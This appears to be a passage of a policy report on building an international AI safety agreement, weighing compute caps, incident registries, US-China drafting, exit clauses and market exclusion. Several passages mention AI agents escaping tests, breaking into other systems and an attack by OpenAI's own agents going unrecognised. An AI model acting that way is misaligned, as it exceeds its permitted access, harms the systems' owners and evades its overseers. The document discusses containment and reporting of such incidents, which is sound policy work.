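Nuclear energy posed much the same problem. The UN's technical committee reported in 1946 that most of the steps needed for peaceful atomic energy were also needed for weapons. Inspectors later found a workable dividing line in how far uranium is enriched. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so an inspector who finds 60 per cent has reason to ask questions. AI has no equivalent measure yet. The closest is the amount of computing used in training, which becomes less informative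 as algorithms improve.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) addresses a related objection, that AI is intangible software, unlike nuclear material. AI chips are physical, so inspectors could count them. The paper also points out that the IAEA has the Non-Proliferation Treaty behind it. Inspectors need rules to enforce, and without agreed limits on what happens inside data centres, a body that could visit them would have little to report.

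#### More AI may always be better

A country that can destroy its enemy even after suffering a surprise attack gains little from another thousand nuclear warheads, and this made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits in the 1970s. Zaidi and Dafoe don't see a point where improvements in AI stop mattering much, because a better system might always give its owner an advantage.

The best reply is that the advantage ends once nobody can control the system, since its owner can no longer use it as a weapon. But this reply works only on a government that already accepts the first premise of the shared-interest argument. For a government that expects to keep control, the lack of a plateau is a reason to race.

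#### Governments disagree about the harm

The danger of losing control of AI is harder to picture than the danger of the atomic bomb was after Hiroshima, and the incidents of 2026 caused modest damage. Advocates reply that governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The aircraft flights that produced the strongest evidence were still under way when the delegates met. Negotiators therefore started with a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals and agreed to review it as the science improved, and an AI agreement could do the same.

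The governments negotiating the Montreal Protocol in 1987 disagreed about why the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing, but they all accepted the ground and satellite measurements showing that it was. Delegates to an AI conference would instead have developers' incident reports and some test results, and some of the strongest models would be ones that no foreign government had examined.

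## What could win members where the argument alone does not

A government can believe that uncontrolled AI would ruin it and still stay out of a global body, because it distrusts its rivals or thinks it would give up too much by joining. More warnings won't change that, so some advocates have suggested asking less of members, letting the two leading powers go first, or attaching rewards and penalties to membership. Others propose making it easier to leave, or dividing the work between several bodies.

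### Starting with incidents and containment

The scientists' open letter of 13 October proposed a body that would only set containment standards and keep an incident registry. According to Report, the registry would eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to adopt strict standards immediately instead of waiting for governments, and to block outside network access at first, under independent oversight, for any model that can hack.

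A registry would give governments some of the shared facts they lack. Suppose officials recognise a new kind of failure only after seeing three similar cases. If 12 cases are spread evenly across six countries, each country sees two and none recognises the failure. By pooling their reports, all six could recognise it after the third case.

Containment can benefit a state even while a race continues. In the worked game, when both states race at a 15 per cent chance of disaster, each percentage point off that risk adds 4.5 to each state's payoff. If a state can remove half a point by containing its own models properly, it gains 2.25, whatever its rival does. Even if the extra care slows it down, it still gains overall as long as its chance of winning doesn't fall from 50 per cent to below about 47. If it joined a body with common standards, it could also benefit from its rival removing another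 half point. This might appeal to the United States and China, since neither has to trust the other before it starts.

Critics can fairly call this too little. A registry records failures after they happen, and containment during testing doesn't help once a company releases a model to customers. Neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The best reply is that the International Atomic Energy Agency also started weak and gained powers after each alarm.

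At Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, António Guterres asked countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). This would suit India, which prefers the UN and wants to be present when others write the rules, but it would probably not persuade the Trump administration. Chatham House warned that the UN's habit of working by consensus risks reducing any AI text to the lowest common denominator. Governments could limit that problem by using the framework to settle definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident, and leaving stricter commitments to smaller groups. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

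### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The opposite approach is to settle the hardest question first, between the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues drafted such an agreement in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would have to keep training runs within the cap of 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor any above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model that way, though people could keep using existing models.

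This design addresses the contest over agenda control because no majority could outvote either power. Each could also check on the other with its own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The two leaders would therefore eventually need everyone else's cooperation. Scher and colleagues propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that fails.

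The United States would have to give up the most under the proposal. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that it would lose its lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also said that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. China might find the equal status attractive, but it would still have to admit inspectors to its data centres.

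India, the EU and Britain could reasonably complain that two countries were deciding everyone's future. The Council could expand to include states with particular leverage over AI, though Scher and colleagues wanted to keep it small so that it could change the rules quickly. As a compromise, the Council could set the limits and all members could decide how to share the benefits. That might win over Britain and perhaps the EU, but India would want to know how it could earn a Council seat.

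To make the politics easier, Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building and transparency and add the limits later. The delay would give better algorithms time to weaken the cap on training compute. They used an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap in three years could match one that would need 27 times as much computing power today. A government reluctant to accept a training limit is also unlikely to accept the research restrictions meant to stop algorithms from weakening it.

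### Paying for membership

In the example game, a country that doesn't lead in AI gains only 0.6 by raising the chance of joint restraint by one percentage point. If it gives up 10 to join, someone would have to offer it benefits worth at least 9.4.

On the same numbers, each leader would gain only about 0.7 from that country's membership, so it would offer only things worth much more to the recipient than the leader loses by providing them. Test results, training courses and access to an existing model fit that description. Advanced chips don't, because each chip sent to India is one fewer in the US.

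Governments are already bargaining over access to American AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, as Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reported. G7 leaders met in France the following week and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Britain later had trouble getting models for its AI Security Institute, which supports his argument.

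A guarantee of access could therefore attract Britain, the EU and India. Access to chips may be the most valuable benefit for the EU. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports that Macron told a business audience in Paris that Europe still depended on Taiwan and the United States, and that progress was very difficult without TSMC and Nvidia. Countries could also supply one another. In a blueprint that the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European institutions called on states to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent.

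None of this would offer the United States much, since it already has the models and the chips. China would want relief from chip controls, which is the concession Washington least wants to make.

A safety body might also spread the means of building dangerous AI. Members could reduce this risk by renting out computing power in monitored data centres, where the operator can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. But customers fear that power when only the White House holds it. If cutting off a member required a vote of the body, access would be more dependable, and the US would lose a convenient means of pressure.

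### Penalising absence

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive, and Macron has begun moving in a similar direction on AI. The Paris Call doesn't go that far. In the text the Élysée published, its signatories affirmed their "shared interest" in safe AI and accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promise to test frontier models for malicious uses and loss of control, and to put the results that aren't sensitive in a public repository. They also promise that developers will disclose known risks, and that governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Besides the six countries, the signatories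 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and non-profits such as LawZero and SaferAI, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and leaders from Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their governments didn't sign. The list of participants included nobody from the EU's institutions. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the Élysée's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. A government therefore loses nothing by staying out.

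Macron came closer to proposing a penalty in an interview with the newspaper Les Echos. Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* reports him saying that companies would accept the principle of audits and certification before their models reached children, and that the law should ban uses that endanger children. He promised to seek EU rules and to press the Americans and Canadians to follow. France would struggle to act alone, because it must notify the European Commission of draft rules for online services. A wider version of such rules would make the principles of the Paris Call a condition for selling any frontier model in the EU, whichever country it came from.

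Such a condition would influence companies first. In the game between two companies, a company that raced alone faced a 12 per cent chance of disaster but had a payoff of 76, compared with 50 if both held back. If countries that accounted for 30 per cent of the prize barred it from their markets, its payoff from racing alone would fall to 49.6, and it would no longer gain by breaking an agreement. The EU, Britain and India produce about a quarter of the world's output, and adding Japan and Canada would bring the share to roughly 30 per cent. This assumes that customers are the prize. A company that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world economy might not be deterred by losing European customers.

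The US would probably retaliate. According to Médias24, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine before the G7 summit in June unless France dropped its tax on big technology companies, and Canada had given up a similar tax the year before to save its trade talks with the US. A safety test is easier to defend than a tax that falls mostly on American companies, especially if the French company Mistral has to pass it too. Retaliation also costs the US more when many countries act together.

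The condition would still affect the two leaders unequally. American companies mostly sell access to models that they run themselves, and a regulator can block that access. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which Europeans could still download. American officials would notice, and to answer them the EU would have to apply the same rules to any company that offers a service built on such a model.

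### Making it possible to leave

Some governments may worry more about being stuck in a bad agreement than about its immediate drawbacks. An EU that hopes to catch up would dislike a permanent cap on AI, and so would India. To address this, Finke proposed a five-year limit on training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

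This would leave the hardest scientific question until researchers know more. A date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments and companies would argue about how much was enough. A long period without accidents might only show that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke reviewed specified when its purpose would be complete.

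A fixed end can encourage cheating. If members are in a prisoner's dilemma and know which year will be the last, each has reason to cheat in that year, and because each can foresee that the others will, it also has reason to cheat sooner. Finke's plan also lets a state that wants to race end the agreement by refusing every set of conditions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some hope, since it had an initial term of 25 years and its members made it permanent in 1995. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' battleships, and the limits lapsed two years later.

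Finke would also let any member leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. That might reassure the United States, which has left many treaties and would want to be able to leave this one. But it would give the other members little protection, because a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within seven hours of leaving. The notice period would be the only warning, so inspectors would have to stay until its last day. Finke would leave out the exit clause if every state capable of building frontier AI had joined.

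### Dividing the work among four institutions

A single organisation that inspects, shares benefits and limits AI gives every government something to object to. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University instead split the work among four institutions:

1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers and tests their models.
2. An International AI Agency aligns these national rules, checks that countries apply them and helps to share the benefits of AI.
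3. A Secure Chips Agreement allows advanced chips to go only to countries that the agency has certified.
4. The United States and its allies train frontier models together in a partnership with companies.

Belfield wrote this in September 2024 and published it in July 2025. Chips connect the four parts because a country would need chips for its AI industry and could get them only by accepting oversight. This might work better than in the nuclear trade, which has more suppliers. Belfield found that each of the nuclear industry's controlled goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

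Britain and the EU could join the agency with little difficulty, because it would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The United States would lead the partnership and could keep its military work out of the agency. The plan relied partly on American regulation, which Belfield counted among the steps already taken, but Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

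China would have more reason to object. Belfield left agreements with adversaries until the last phase of the partnership, and by then China might see the whole arrangement as export controls run by an international body. India would see the Secure Chips Agreement as similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could answer some of these complaints by certifying any country that met its safety standard. India could then qualify by its own efforts, which it could never do under the nuclear treaty. China might also qualify, but Washington would then have to sell it chips it now withholds, and few in Congress would vote for that.

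### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thought a durable system might emerge only after a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighed the drawbacks of cooperating. The United States can regulate its companies itself, so it gains little by letting others constrain them. Middle powers worry more about getting access to AI than about governing it. Governments also disagree about basic facts, and developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold them.

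The events of 2026 partly support this. The Call for Control, the American and Chinese incident channel, the White House accord and the Paris Call all came within four months of the attack on Hugging Face. Chatham House had described global talks as at a standstill, and an incident much less serious than a catastrophe restarted them. But none of these texts imposes a binding limit on frontier AI, and Trump dismissed global rules at the UN two months after the attack. A more serious incident might produce stronger commitments, but we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether it would.

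A crisis would also affect how much rivals trust each other. In the assurance game, a state needed to be 75 per cent sure its rival would hold back before it did the same. Suppose a disaster convinces it that the risk is 16 per cent if one side races and 20 per cent if both do, up from 12 and 15. It would then need to be only 44 per cent sure, so a government that was 60 per cent sure before the disaster would switch from racing to holding back. But if the disaster also made it suspect its rival of causing the damage or hiding the evidence, and its confidence fell to 40 per cent, it would keep racing even though it now thought the risk was higher.

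Two earlier disasters show how much international agreement depends on knowing the cause. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the fallout, so the Soviet Union could not deny the accident for long. By the end of September, both superpowers had signed a convention that required states to warn others of nuclear accidents. Diplomats could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued guidelines on the subject. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, but the United States and China quarrelled over its origin. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, after the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations.

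The cause of an AI disaster could easily remain disputed, as the origin of Covid-19 has, since even OpenAI did not at first recognise the attack by its own agents. Governments could prepare by agreeing now that developers must keep records of what their agents do, and by deciding who would examine those records. Waiting for a crisis is also risky because governments might be unable to respond if the first great one involves a superintelligence beyond human control.

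### One offer to all five powers

The most promising parts of these proposals fit into one small agreement on incidents and containment. It would create a permanent body with a small staff, no inspectors and no power to limit AI capabilities.

| Term | Obstacle it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| Members report any AI agent that escapes from a test or breaks into someone else's system within 72 hours, without describing how the model works | Lack of common facts, and fear of exposing secrets |
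| Members hold their developers to a shared containment standard, and their own institutes check it | Refusal to admit foreign inspectors |
| The United States and China prepare the first draft together, and any member may depart from the standard if it tells the others | Fear of a rival's control |
| Members receive warnings, test methods and training for testers | The weak incentive for countries that don't lead |
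| Once members make up 30 per cent of world output, they may exclude developers that don't meet the standard | Free-riding |
| The agreement lasts five years, members may leave at a year's notice, and reporting continues until they do | Fear of being stuck |

The United States would give up only as much secrecy as membership requires. Under the White House accord, its leading developers should already be watching for such break-ins. A president could probably join without a treaty. Most early reports would concern American companies, which would be embarrassing, but a foreign victim would probably find out anyway, and Washington is better off explaining first. Trump would still dislike the permanent body and would probably refuse the exclusion clause. He might accept the reporting duty alone, as an extension of the incident channel he already has with Xi.

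China would get equal status in the drafting and keep its model weights private. It would probably also ask for chips, which this offer doesn't include. Other members would wonder whether China's reports were honest. They could check some of them, because an agent that breaks into a foreign system leaves traces there, and the victim's government would also report the attack. An escape that never left China could stay secret. This is a serious gap, but an escape inside an American company could also stay secret if the company didn't tell its own government.

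The EU would learn about failures inside American data centres before they affected Europe, which its own law can't ensure. Reporting would resemble what developers already do under the AI Act. The EU would insist on the right to keep stricter rules at home, so that nobody could use a weak global standard against the Act. The Commission would also want reporting to start before all 27 member states had ratified.

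For Britain, the offer fits well with the Manchester Compact and gives the AI Security Institute an obvious role in writing the tests. Britain would sign quickly if the United States did. If the United States objected, Britain would have to weigh those benefits against its early access to American models, and judging by its record so far, it would probably wait.

India would have few incidents to report and would receive warnings about the foreign models it relies on. It would object to a first draft written by two other countries, so it would need a guaranteed chance to amend the text and a seat on any governing council. It would also worry that reports of attacks on Indian systems would show China and Pakistan where those systems were weak. The body's staff could withhold the victim's name and the details of the flaw until the flaw is fixed. Training for Indian testers would probably do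 more to persuade India to sign than anything in the text about superintelligence.
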